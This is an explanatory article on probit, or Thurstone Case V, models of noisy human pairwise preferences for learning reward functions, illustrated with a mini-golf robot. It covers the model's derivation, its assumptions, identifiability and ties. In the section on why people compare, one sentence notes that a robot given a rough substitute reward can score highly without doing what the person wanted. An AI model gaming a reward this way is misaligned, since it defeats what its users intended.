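# Probit models of noisy human preferences in reward learning

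## Learning a reward function from comparisons

In reward learning, a program infers from human feedback what a person wants a machine to do. In one common form, a person watches two examples of behaviour and picks the better one, and the program uses many such choices to fit a reward function, which gives behaviour a numerical score for quality. People do not choose consistently, so the program also needs a model of how their answers vary. One such model, the probit model, assumes that a person compares two noisy impressions of quality and that the noise follows a normal distribution.

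Researchers use probit models in robotics, in measuring what language models prefer, and in preference learning with Gaussian processes (probability distributions over functions). For this last use, *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) credits them with well-calibrated uncertainty estimates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a close relative, the logistic or Bradley–Terry model, as the most common choice for reward training in language models.

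### Trajectories and rewards

A state is a robot's situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of its arm. An action is what the robot does next, such as sending a command to a motor. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete swing of the arm. A reward function R gives each trajectory a number for how good the person finds it. This number is often the sum of a reward for each time step, but Bıyık (2022) notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that R can be any function of the whole trajectory.

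Once a program has a reward function, it can search for behaviour with a high reward, either by planning or by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. The reward function therefore largely determines what the robot does.

In a mini-golf experiment from *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) had a Fetch robot, a wheeled base with one arm, hit a ball towards eight targets. Each participant gave the targets distinct scores from 2 to 9. The robot was given neither the scores nor the targets' locations. The experimenters fixed some of the arm's joints, so shots differed only in speed and angle. These two numbers summarize a whole trajectory, and roboticists call such numbers features. Learning R here means learning which combinations of speed and angle the person likes.

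### Why people compare

In mini-golf, a person could, with some patience, write the reward function as a list of target positions and scores. For most tasks, the reward function is harder to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to define "clean" or "properly scrambled" using those readings. A rough substitute is easy to write, but a robot can then earn a high reward without doing what the person wanted.

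Learning from demonstrations avoids having to write a reward function by hand. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program uses recordings of an expert to infer a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is close to the best available. The expert must be able to perform the task with the robot's body, which is hard when the robot is an arm with many joints and harder still when its shape is nothing like a person's. Demonstrations can also mislead even when the robot is easy to control. Bıyık cites work by Basu and colleagues on self-driving cars, which suggests that people want a car to drive more timidly than they do. If so, owners would dislike a car that copied their own driving.

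Scoring takes less skill, since the person only has to watch a shot and rate it. But people find it hard to put a number on a trajectory, and verbal labels are no more reliable. Early work on human–robot interaction asked users whether a robot should move at a slow, medium or fast speed. According to *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), researchers moved to pairwise comparisons because users understood words like "slow" differently. Comparisons don't require users to share a scale. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning. They also used about an hour of human feedback to teach simulated robots behaviours, including a backflip, that a person can recognise but would struggle to specify.

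The same reasoning applies to text. Lambert observes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Some developers ask annotators to rate how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of up to eight points, and then reduce the rating to a binary choice before training.

Each comparison carries little information. A demonstration supplies an action for every state along the way, while a choice between two trajectories supplies at most one bit. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips, each clip one to two seconds long. They took three to five seconds over an average pair, so a task required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. That is far less than the thousands of hours of experience that some reinforcement learning systems need, but it gives a program only a small amount of data,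 and some of the answers are wrong.

### One query and its answer

A query is a pair of trajectories, A and B, that the robot shows to a person. The answer is the person's choice between them. In the mini-golf game, the robot might hit the ball towards a blue target in shot A and towards a green one in shot B, then ask which shot was better.

Suppose a person scores the blue target (A) 7 and the green target (B) 6. Then R(A) = 7 and R(B) = 6, and the reward difference, written Δ, is R(A) − R(B) = 1. A careful person answers "A". The program receives only this answer, not the scores or their difference. Adding ten points to every target's score would not change any answer, so comparisons alone carry information about differences in reward but cannot determine the absolute level of R.

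### Why the higher reward cannot always win

Under the simplest rule connecting rewards with answers, the person chooses A with probability 1 if R(A) is greater than R(B), and with probability 0 otherwise. Christiano and colleagues used this rule in some of their experiments, where a simulated judge always picked the clip with the higher true reward. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) also use it, turning each answer into a constraint on the reward function and having a solver look for a function that meets every constraint. They suggest this method for answers from a language model, where they see less reason to assume the kind of noise the logistic model describes.

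The rule fails when people give the answers, as the likelihood shows. The likelihood is the probability of the observed answers given a reward function R, treated as a function of R. If each answer depends only on its own query and on R, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers.

Now suppose the person answers the same query twice, choosing A the first time and B the second. Any reward function with R(A) above R(B) gives the second answer probability zero, any with R(B) above R(A) gives the first answer probability zero, and a tie gives both probability zero. Because the probability of the data set is the product of the probabilities of its answers, it is zero under every reward function, even if five hundred other answers agree perfectly with one another. A solver that treats the answers as constraints would find no solution. Choosing A over B, B over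 C and then C over A has the same effect, even without a repeated query.

The rule still fails if a coin flip decides ties, because the contradictory answers then have a positive probability only if R(A) and R(B) are exactly equal. One "B" after a hundred "A"s would force the conclusion that the person likes the two shots equally, which is absurd.

A single wrong answer can cause a failure that is harder to notice and arguably worse. Suppose the person sees the query once and presses the wrong button. The answers may not contradict each other, so the program runs without an error. But the person's true reward function now has likelihood zero, and no number of later answers can raise it.

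Both failures matter because people do not always answer comparisons reliably. Bıyık and colleagues allow for a user who answers the same query differently on different occasions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the feedback used to train language models as noisy, subjective and often heterogeneous. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that a person answers a query at random.

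### Replacing certainty with probability

A response model replaces the strict rule with a probability between 0 and 1. The person is more likely to choose the trajectory with the higher reward, but always has some chance of choosing the other.

The probit model takes its probabilities from the normal distribution. This distribution is symmetric about its mean, and its standard deviation measures how widely it spreads: about 68% of draws land within one standard deviation of the mean. The standard normal distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two functions describe it. The density, φ(x), is the height of the bell curve at x. The cumulative distribution function, Φ(x), is the probability that a draw lands below x, or in other words the area under the curve to the left of x. Some values are worth keeping in mind:

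- Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16
- Φ(0) = 0.5
- Φ(1) ≈ 0.84
- Φ(2) ≈ 0.98

The probit model divides the reward difference by a measure of the noise, then applies Φ to get the probability that the person chooses A.

With a response model, a program can weigh reward functions against each other instead of ruling them out. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions before any answers come in. It multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by the function's likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the distribution over reward functions given the answers. Bıyık applies this step after every query, using the posterior from one answer as the prior for the next.

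Suppose, for example, that only two reward functions are possible. Under the first, the blue shot, A, is better, and the person chooses it with probability Φ(1), or 0.84. Under the second, the green shot, B, is better by the same margin, and the person chooses A with probability 0.16. Each reward function has a prior probability of 0.5. The robot asks the same query three times, and the person answers "A", "A" and "B".

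| Answers so far | Likelihood if blue is better | Likelihood if green is better | Posterior that blue is better | Same posterior under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1 |
| A, A | 0.706 | 0.026 | 0.96 | 1 |
| A, A, B | 0.113 | 0.022 | 0.84 | Undefined (0/0) |

Under the strict rule, the program is certain after one answer and has no candidate reward functions left after three. The stray "B" only lowers the program's confidence under the response model. It exactly cancels one of the two "A"s because the person is equally likely to err in either direction.

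How much one answer should count depends on how reliable the person is. If the person picked the better shot 99 times in 100 instead of 84, the two "A" answers would raise the posterior to 0.9999, and the "B" answer would lower it to 0.99.

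## From Gaussian noise to a choice probability

In the probit model, the person still picks whichever trajectory looks better, as under the strict rule, but no longer perceives R(A) and R(B) exactly. The choice probability follows from this change in a few lines of algebra.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose that a person watching trajectory A perceives its reward as R(A) + e(A), where e(A) is a random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise scale. Trajectory B has its own error, e(B), drawn independently from the same distribution. Both errors take new values each time the person answers, even if the query is the same.

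In the earlier mini-golf example, blue (A) scores 7 and green (B) scores 6. With σ = 1, the errors on one occasion might be −0.4 for blue and +0.3 for green. The perceived rewards are then 6.6 and 6.3, so the person answers "A". An hour later, the errors might be −0.8 and +0.5. The perceived rewards are then 6.2 and 6.5, so the person answers "B", even though their opinion of the targets hasn't changed.

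The person chooses A when R(A) + e(A) is greater than R(B) + e(B). Collecting the rewards on one side and the errors on the other turns this condition into

Δ > e(B) − e(A).

We still need the probability that the difference between the errors falls below Δ. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. Here its mean is 0 and its variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ², because the variances of independent variables add even when one variable is subtracted from the other. The standard deviation is therefore σ√2, or about 1.41σ. It is less than 2σ because the two errors sometimes have the same sign and partly cancel when subtracted.

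Dividing both sides of the condition by √2σ leaves a standard normal variable on the right, so the probability of choosing A is Φ of the left-hand side:

P(A chosen) = Φ(z), where z = Δ/(√2σ).

With Δ = 1 and σ = 1, z is 0.71 and the person chooses the blue shot 76% of the time. Doubling the noise to σ = 2 lowers this to 64%, and halving it to σ = 0.5 raises it to 92%. As σ shrinks towards zero, the magnitude of z grows without limit for any nonzero Δ, and the choice probabilities approach those of the strict rule.

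Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, derive the same formula differently. They average the strict rule's probability of 0 or 1 over every possible pair of errors, weighting each pair by its probability density. The double integral simplifies to Φ(z). They note in a footnote that any other distribution could in principle replace the Gaussian. The Gaussian is convenient because the difference between the errors is also Gaussian.

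### Two meanings of σ

Papers define σ differently. An earlier paper on the mini-golf robot, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020), uses it as above, for the noise on one trajectory, so its formula contains √2σ. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) applies Φ to the reward difference divided by σ, with no √2, which is the same model if σ means the noise in the difference. In *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, Tsukida and Gupta (2011) remove σ by setting the variance of each item's noise to one half, so that the variance of the difference is 1.

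These conventions are all valid, but mixing them causes errors. If Δ = 1 and σ = 1, the probability of choosing A is 76% under the first convention and 84% under the second. Copying a noise value from a paper that uses one of these two conventions into code written for the other makes the noise wrong by a factor of about 1.41. From here on, σ means the noise on a single trajectory.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

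The derivation goes back to *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927), in which Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, tried to explain why people give different answers about the same pair of objects. His examples were lifted weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting. He supposed that each object causes a reaction in the observer, which he called the discriminal process, and that the observer uses this reaction to judge how heavy or how excellent the object is. He kept the name vague on purpose, because the argument works whether the reaction is mental or physiological.

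An observer's reaction to the same object varies from one occasion to the next. Thurstone took the most common reaction as the object's position on the scale, which corresponds to R(A) in reward learning. He called the standard deviation of the reactions the discriminal dispersion, which corresponds to σ. In his account, the dispersion depends on the object as well as the observer. Beautiful but unusual handwriting, or handwriting in German script, might draw more variable judgments than ordinary handwriting because readers have prejudices about it. He also thought that practice probably reduces the dispersion without changing the positions. For example, a trained observer sees two lights as no brighter than before but tells them apart more often.

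He stated the general result in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in the same year. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the dispersions of A and B, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Then

R(A) − R(B) = z √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the errors. Thurstone used the law in the opposite direction from the derivation above, starting with the proportion of times an observer chose A. He looked up the z for which Φ(z) equals that proportion, then used it to calculate the distance between the two objects. If an observer chooses A 76% of the time, z is 0.71. With equal dispersions and no correlation, A then lies one dispersion above B.

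The correlation ρ allows the errors in the two judgments to be related. A reader in a generous mood may overrate both samples of handwriting, which makes ρ positive and the difference less noisy. If one sample looks unusually fine, the other may look worse beside it, and this contrast makes ρ negative and the difference noisier.

In this general form, the law always has more unknowns than data if each pair of objects has its own correlation, because each pair supplies only one proportion. Thurstone therefore described five cases, most of which add a simplifying assumption.

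| Case | Who judges | Assumption | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One person, many times per pair | The correlation is the same for every pair | √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) |
| II | A group, each person once per pair | Perceived values are also normal across the group | √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) |
| III | Either | The correlation is zero | √(σ₁² + σ₂²) |
| IV | Either | The dispersions differ only slightly | About (σ₁ + σ₂)/√2 |
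| V | Either | The dispersions are equal | √2σ |

The simpler cases need fewer objects. Case I needs at least five, which give ten proportions for nine unknowns. Case III needs at least four. In Case V the positions are the only unknowns, so two objects are enough, and a third gives one extra proportion, which can be used to check the model.

Case V is the probit model used in reward learning. Thurstone recommended it for "rather coarse scaling", warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test, and expected Case IV to prove the most useful. Psychologists nevertheless preferred the simpler Case V. *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons* (Mosteller, 1951) reported that they used it quite frequently and that it reproduced observed proportions rather well. Case V has a further advantage in reward learning. Thurstone's observers judged a short list of objects repeatedly,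 while a robot may show new trajectories in every query. Giving each trajectory its own dispersion would add an unknown every time, with hardly any data to estimate it.

### What the model assumes

The derivation relies on five premises about the person who answers:

- A single number, R, captures everything about a trajectory that matters to the choice. A person who cares about both the accuracy and the gentleness of a shot must combine them into one value, and that value must stay the same whichever other shot appears beside it.
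- The error in each perceived reward is normal.
- The error has the same standard deviation for every trajectory.
- The errors on the two trajectories are independent.
- The person always chooses the trajectory with the higher perceived reward, however small the gap, and never answers "equal".

Case V does not require independent errors. Mosteller showed that it works unchanged as long as every pair of errors has the same correlation. The variance of the difference is then 2σ²(1 − ρ) instead of 2σ², and since this is the same for every pair, the correlation only changes the overall amount of noise. Mosteller thought this made the model much more believable. The correlations between attitude questions on one topic might easily be nearly equal, such as 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42, but it is hard to imagine that all of them are zero.

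Thurstone knew that the last premise is an approximation. Observers probably misjudge very small differences in either direction. These mistakes would cancel out if small differences favoured A and B equally often. When A is the better object, small differences favour it slightly more often, so the mistakes do not quite cancel. Thurstone judged the effect too slight to matter except in very refined experiments.

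Two continuous errors almost never produce exactly equal perceived rewards, so the model doesn't account for the ties that appear in the data when the interface has an "equal" button. Tsukida and Gupta say that experimenters generally forbid ties or count each as half a vote for each option. Some models give ties their own probability, and *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) names two from the statistics literature, the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models.

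### Is normality an assumption?

Normal noise looks like the hardest of the five premises to defend. Nobody can observe a perceived reward, so it is not obvious how anyone could learn its distribution. Thurstone replied that, for a single observer, normality is part of his definition of the scale rather than an assumption.

Suppose we could record a person's impressions of the blue shot on some scale of quality, and the impressions had a skewed distribution. We could make the distribution normal by stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others. This would not be allowed for lengths or temperatures, because a ruler or thermometer fixes the spacing in advance, but no instrument does this for quality. Thurstone regarded the psychological scale as an artificial construct, so he was free to choose a spacing that made the impressions normally distributed.

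The psychologist S. S. Stevens called the procedure "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales", as quoted in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models* (Adams and Messick, 1957). He objected that Thurstone turned a ranking into a scale with meaningful distances by assuming the distribution he needed.

Adams and Messick answer that stretching the scale is guaranteed to make only one object's distribution normal. Once the scale is spaced to make impressions of the blue shot normal, impressions of the green shot must also be normal on that scale, and they may not be. They work this out for a related method in which people sort objects into ordered categories, and find that several distributions usually cannot be made normal together. If the distributions may have any shape, every possible data set fits, and the data determine only the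 order of the category boundaries. Stevens was therefore right that the distances come from the shape of the noise, but wrong to think that no data could contradict an assumed shape.

Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, points out that for paired comparisons, a single equation contains everything testable in Case V. For any three trajectories A, B and C, the z value for A against C must equal the z value for A against B plus the z value for B against C. If a person chooses blue over green 76% of the time and green over red 76% of the time, both z values are about 0.71. They sum to about 1.41, so the person should choose blue over red 92% of the time. If the true figure were 84%, no rewards and noise scale could make Case V fit. A single pair cannot refute the model, because some z value matches any proportion strictly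 between 0 and 1.

Thurstone proposed a version of this test that uses many objects at once. An experimenter picks two reference objects, has the observer compare every other object with each of them, and converts the proportions to z values. The experimenter then plots each object as a point, with its z value for the first reference on the horizontal axis and its z value for the second on the vertical axis. If the noise is normal and all dispersions are equal, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Thurstone took a straight line as proof of normality and a slope of 1 as proof of equal dispersions, but the evidence is weaker than that because other bell-shaped distributions also give nearly straight lines, and real proportions scatter around any line.

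Thurstone reported in *Psychophysical Analysis* that most of his experiments gave distributions reasonably close to normal, but that the normal curve did not apply to certain stimuli. He also said that a rectangular distribution, in which all errors within a range are equally likely, leads to gross discrepancies with the data, and he urged others to try triangular and other shapes. He wrote in *A Mental Unit of Measurement* that normality "is not blindly assumed. It is tested for." This is more defensible than his claim that normality involves no assumption of any kind.

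An experimenter could learn a lot about the noise from choices that pass the test. Thurstone seems to have assumed that if choices between pairs follow the Case V equation exactly, the underlying errors must be normal. Yellott notes that nobody could have known this in 1927. It follows from a theorem that Harald Cramér proved in 1936: if the sum of two independent variables is normal, each variable is normal. The conclusion depends on the errors being independent. If the same random amount, whatever its distribution, is added to the perceived rewards of both trajectories, it cancels in the comparison, so the individual errors can be far from normal without changing any choice probability.

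Thurstone's argument from definition applies less widely in reward learning than it did in his laboratory. He limited it to one observer and accepted that normality across a group of people is a real assumption. The argument also requires a scale that can be stretched freely. Participants in the mini-golf experiment wrote down scores from 2 to 9, and the noise need not be normal on a scale chosen that way. The same problem arises when a program restricts the form of R, for example to a weighted sum of features or a sum of rewards over time steps. Stretching the scale unevenly would generally mean that R was no longer such a sum, so normal noise becomes an assumption that may be false. This assumption is also harder to check directly than it was for Thurstone, because a program that asks each query only once has no proportions to put into Yellott's equation. Such a program has to judge the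 model by how well it predicts new answers.

### What the answers cannot reveal

Even if all five premises hold, the answers leave two things about the reward function undetermined, because R and σ appear in the formula only through the ratio Δ/σ.

One is the absolute level of R, as with the ten extra points in the mini-golf game. The other is the scale: multiplying both R and σ by the same positive number changes nothing, because the number cancels in the ratio. All of these descriptions of the mini-golf player therefore give a 76% chance of choosing blue over green:

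| R(blue) | R(green) | σ | z | P(blue chosen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 107 | 106 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 14 | 12 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Applying the same shift or rescaling to every trajectory leaves the likelihood of every possible data set unchanged, so more answers would not help to tell the descriptions apart. Tsukida and Gupta compare this to temperature scales, since Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero in different places and use degrees of different sizes. Ratios of differences stay the same, so if blue beats green by twice as much as green beats red, this remains true under every permitted change.

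Because the scale is free, comparisons alone cannot show how much a person cares about the difference between two options. Someone who chooses blue over green only 60% of the time may care little about the difference, or may care a great deal but judge shots badly. For the same reason, if one person's fitted function has a larger reward difference than another's, that does not show that the first person cares more.

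The ambiguity is mostly harmless when the reward is used to choose behaviour, because the trajectory with the highest reward stays the highest after a shift or a positive rescaling. Two situations need care. If trajectories differ in length, adding a constant to the reward for each time step is not the same as adding a constant to R, because longer trajectories collect the constant more often. And if an engineer combines the learned reward with another term, such as a penalty for energy use, the scale of the learned reward determines how much it counts.

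A program still needs particular numbers, so its designer removes the freedom by convention. To fix the constant, Bıyık and colleagues set R to 0 at one arbitrary point in the space of trajectory features. This rules out no preferences, because subtracting a reward function's value at that point from the whole function changes no comparison. Tsukida and Gupta suggest setting either one item's score or the average score to zero.

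There are two common ways to fix the scale. One is to set σ = 1, as Thurstone did in effect by using the dispersion as his unit. A reward difference of 2 then means two standard deviations of the noise on one trajectory. The other is to fix the scale of R and estimate σ from the answers. Chu and Ghahramani do this with a prior that gives each unknown reward a standard deviation of 1, and fit σ to the data. A designer who both limits the size of R and sets σ is assuming how consistent the person is, and that assumption may not fit the answers.

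When R is a weighted sum of features, some weights may also be undetermined. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can identify only the directions in weight space that affect reward differences. For example, if every mini-golf shot starts from the same position, a feature for the starting position adds the same amount to every reward, so the answers provide no information about its weight. Liu and colleagues describe two ways to handle this: imposing a normalisation constraint, or interpreting the fitted function only through the comparisons and rankings it implies.

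## What happens when two rewards are close

Under the probit model, people make most of their mistakes on pairs with nearly equal rewards. Whether a reward difference Δ is small depends on the noise, so it helps to measure Δ in units of the noise scale σ.

| Reward difference Δ | z | P(A chosen) | P(B chosen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1σ | 0.07 | 0.528 | 0.472 |
| 0.5σ | 0.35 | 0.638 | 0.362 |
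| σ | 0.71 | 0.760 | 0.240 |
| 2σ | 1.41 | 0.921 | 0.079 |
| 3σ | 2.12 | 0.983 | 0.017 |

If B is better by the same amount, the last two columns swap. With σ = 1, a person comparing two mini-golf shots a tenth of a point apart picks the better one only slightly more than half the time.

When the reward difference Δ is near zero, the curve is close to a straight line with slope φ(0)/(√2σ) = 1/(2√π σ), or about 0.28/σ. The probability of choosing A is therefore roughly 0.5 + 0.28Δ/σ. This approximation is accurate to within 0.003 for differences up to half a σ, and is about 0.02 too high at one σ. Because the slope is not zero, even a tiny advantage makes the better trajectory slightly more likely to be chosen.

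Psychologists often measure how finely a person can discriminate by the difference the person judges correctly 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and certainty. Φ(z) equals 0.75 when z is about 0.674, so this difference is about 0.95σ.

A robot could try to overcome the noise by repeating a query. Suppose it asks n times, the person's errors are new each time, and the robot wants the proportion of "A" answers to differ from one half by two standard errors. The standard error is √(P(1 − P)/n), where P is the probability of choosing A, so the robot needs

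n = 4P(1 − P)/(P − ½)².

That gives about 11 repeats for a difference of σ, 48 for 0.5σ and 1,255 for 0.1σ. For small differences, n is close to 4π(σ/Δ)², so halving the difference quadruples the number of repeats. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per comparison, so 1,255 repeats of a single pair would take between one and two hours.

Few designers would want to settle which of two nearly equal trajectories is better, since choosing the worse one loses almost no reward. If the robot acts on a single answer, its expected loss is the reward gap Δ times the probability of a mistake. This loss is about 0.05σ when Δ is 0.1σ, peaks at 0.24σ for moderately difficult pairs, where Δ is slightly above σ, and falls back to 0.05σ when Δ is 3σ.

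### Why unreliable answers carry information

*SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, describes this noise in practice. When two videos are of similar quality, annotators have to break the tie subjectively, which adds noise to the data. Comparing close pairs is largely a waste of an annotator's time if the goal is to find out which trajectory is better. But if the goal is to estimate how large the difference is, an answer about a close pair carries more information than an answer about any other pair.

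With 100 answers per pair, we can easily distinguish a Δ of 0 from a Δ of σ, but not a Δ of 4σ from a Δ of 5σ. The expected number of "A"s is about 50 if Δ is 0 and about 76 if Δ is σ. If Δ is 4σ or 5σ, the most likely result is 100 "A"s, with probability 79% and 98% respectively. Such answers reliably identify the better option but are almost useless for measuring how much better it is.

Statisticians measure this with the Fisher information, which captures how sharply the likelihood responds to a change in Δ. After n answers, the variance of a good estimate of Δ is roughly 1 divided by n times the Fisher information. To derive it, take σ as known and write P′ for the slope of P as Δ changes. The log-likelihood of an "A" is log P, with derivative P′/P. The log-likelihood of a "B" is log(1 − P), with derivative −P′/(1 − P). The Fisher information is the average of the squared derivative over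 the two answers:

P × (P′/P)² + (1 − P) × (P′/(1 − P))² = P′²/(P(1 − P)).

Since P = Φ(z) and z = Δ/(√2σ), the slope P′ is φ(z)/(√2σ). The information from one answer is therefore

I(Δ) = φ(z)²/(2σ²Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))).

| Δ | Information per answer, times σ² | Approximate standard error of Δ after 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.318 | 0.18σ |
| σ | 0.265 | 0.19σ |
| 2σ | 0.149 | 0.26σ |
| 3σ | 0.053 | 0.43σ |
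| 4σ | 0.011 | 0.93σ |

The last row is optimistic because all 100 answers are usually "A" at 4σ. When that happens, the likelihood keeps rising as Δ grows, so there is no finite best estimate.

The formula also explains how answers about close pairs can be less reliable yet more informative. Unreliability reduces the information through the denominator, which contains the variance of an answer, P(1 − P). Between Δ = 0 and Δ = 4σ this variance falls by a factor of about 107, which on its own would favour the distant pair. But the squared slope in the numerator falls by a factor of about 2,980, so an answer at 4σ carries about one twenty-eighth of the information of an answer at zero.

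A person who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of the trajectories, however often the robot asked. With noise, the size of the difference between two rewards affects how often the person picks each trajectory. Most programs ask each query only once, so they can't measure this frequency for a single pair. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that such programs have to learn the strength of preferences by generalising between comparisons. This is possible when many pairs share features. For example, fifty single answers about slightly faster and slightly slower shots together provide information about how much the person values speed. For a robot that chooses its own queries, the closest pair is not necessarily the best one to ask about, because the best choice also depends on what the robot has already learned.

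### Similar rewards and similar trajectories

Two trajectories can have close rewards without resembling each other. A gentle shot at a near target and a hard shot at a far one may be worth the same to a player. Two almost identical swings can have very different rewards if one ball stops on the target and the other just misses. Case V, the version of Thurstone's law that the probit model uses, assigns the same preference probability to any two pairs with the same reward difference Δ, however similar the trajectories in each pair are.

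This is a problem if similar trajectories share their noise. When the two errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)), and

z = Δ/(σ√(2(1 − ρ))).

When the rewards differ by Δ = 0.5σ, the person chooses the better trajectory 64% of the time if the errors are independent, 69% if their correlation is 0.5, and 87% if it is 0.9. Correlation changes which comparisons are hard if it is high for some pairs and low for others, but not if it is the same for every pair, as in the case Mosteller considered.

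We would expect such a pattern if R is a weighted sum of features and the person's weights fluctuate from one occasion to the next. On a day when speed matters to them slightly more than usual, the perceived reward of two fast shots rises by about the same amount, so the change mostly cancels when the person compares them. If the weights fluctuate independently, each with standard deviation s, the noise in the comparison has standard deviation s times the distance between the two trajectories in feature space. The probability of preferring one trajectory then depends on the reward difference divided by that distance.

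Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, model choice with a ratio of this kind. They divide the difference in value by the sum of the absolute differences on each feature, weighting each feature by its importance. For example, suppose three features are equally important and the options are (10, 7, 9) and (3, 15, 5). The totals are 26 and 23, so the difference in value is 3. The feature differences are 7, 8 and 4, which sum to 19, so the ratio is 0.16. If (3, 14, 9) replaces the first option, the total is still 26, but the feature differences are now 0, 1 and 4, so the ratio is 0.6. Their model predicts that people find the second comparison easier, although the difference in value is still 3. The ratio reaches its maximum of 1 when one option is at least as good on every feature, so the person has nothing to trade off.

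Shared noise can also make a larger reward difference harder to detect than a smaller one. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5σ, and B is better than C by 0.5σ. A and B are near-identical motions whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, while C is a different kind of motion whose errors are independent of theirs. The person then chooses A over B 87% of the time, B over C 64% of the time, and A over C 76% of the time. Case V rules this out because it implies strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the probability of choosing A over C to be at least as high as the higher of the other two. Models with a distance in the denominator satisfy only the moderate version, which requires it to be at least as high as the lower of the two. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that, unlike looser models, these do not allow A and C to be arbitrarily hard to compare when A is easy to compare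 with B, and B with C.

Noise can also differ between trajectories rather than between pairs. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone (1927) imagined two equally good handwriting samples, one easy to judge and the other ambiguous, and a third, worse sample. Judges might prefer the easy sample to the worst one 90% or 95% of the time, but the ambiguous sample only 70% or 80%. A program that assumed equal noise would underestimate how much better the ambiguous sample is than the worst one.

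Errors may also persist from one query to the next. If a player misjudges where a ball stopped and keeps that impression, the same error enters every comparison involving that shot. Asking again then produces the same answer, so 1,255 repeats would be no better than one. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) simulated this problem with a fictional person's preferences over room temperatures, giving each temperature one fixed error and then generating 80 comparisons. The ordinary probit model, which assumes a new error in each comparison, fitted the errors as if they were real preferences and was far too confident in the result. A model with one shared error per temperature avoided the mistake.

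### When the person may answer "about equal"

Some interfaces let the person decline to choose. The probit model can accommodate this with one extra number, a threshold t. The person perceives a noisy difference, equal to Δ plus a normal error with standard deviation √2σ. They answer "A" if the perceived difference is above t, "B" if it is below −t, and "about equal" if it lies between the two. The same steps that led to Φ(z) now give three probabilities:

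P(A) = Φ((Δ − t)/(√2σ))

P(B) = Φ((−Δ − t)/(√2σ))

P(about equal) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

Setting t to zero recovers the ordinary probit model. With t = 0.5σ, the probabilities are as follows.

| Δ | "A" | "About equal" | "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.362 | 0.276 | 0.362 |
| σ | 0.638 | 0.217 | 0.144 |
| 2σ | 0.856 | 0.106 | 0.039 |
| 3σ | 0.961 | 0.032 | 0.007 |

Even when the rewards are identical, "about equal" is the least common answer in this example, because the noise often pushes the perceived difference past the threshold. The threshold t would have to be about 0.95σ for the person to give that answer half the time when Δ is zero.

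TrueSkill, a rating system for matching players on Xbox Live, uses this construction for drawn games and calls the threshold a draw margin, as Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression*, generalise the probit with several thresholds to model ordered ratings. Applying additional thresholds to a noisy difference would similarly allow more answers, such as "slightly better" and "much better".

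An older theory applies the threshold to the true difference instead of the noisy one. In 1956 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that a person prefers A only if R(A) exceeds R(B) by more than a fixed amount δ, the just noticeable difference. In Benavoli's version of the model, the person reports no noticeable difference when the gap is smaller than δ. Indifference is therefore not transitive. With δ = 0.5, a player would notice no difference between shots worth 7 and 6.6, or between shots worth 6.6 and 6.2, but would prefer the shot worth 7 to the one worth 6.2.

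In Luce's theory, a person who cannot notice a difference below the threshold today will not notice it tomorrow either. The theory makes no prediction if the interface forces a choice, as Horan (2018) observes in *Threshold Luce Rules*. The natural addition is a coin flip, and the better trajectory would then win exactly half the time however often the robot asked. The probit model instead predicts a slight advantage for the better trajectory, which enough repeats would reveal. Above the threshold, Luce's theory allows no wrong answers, just like the strict rule.

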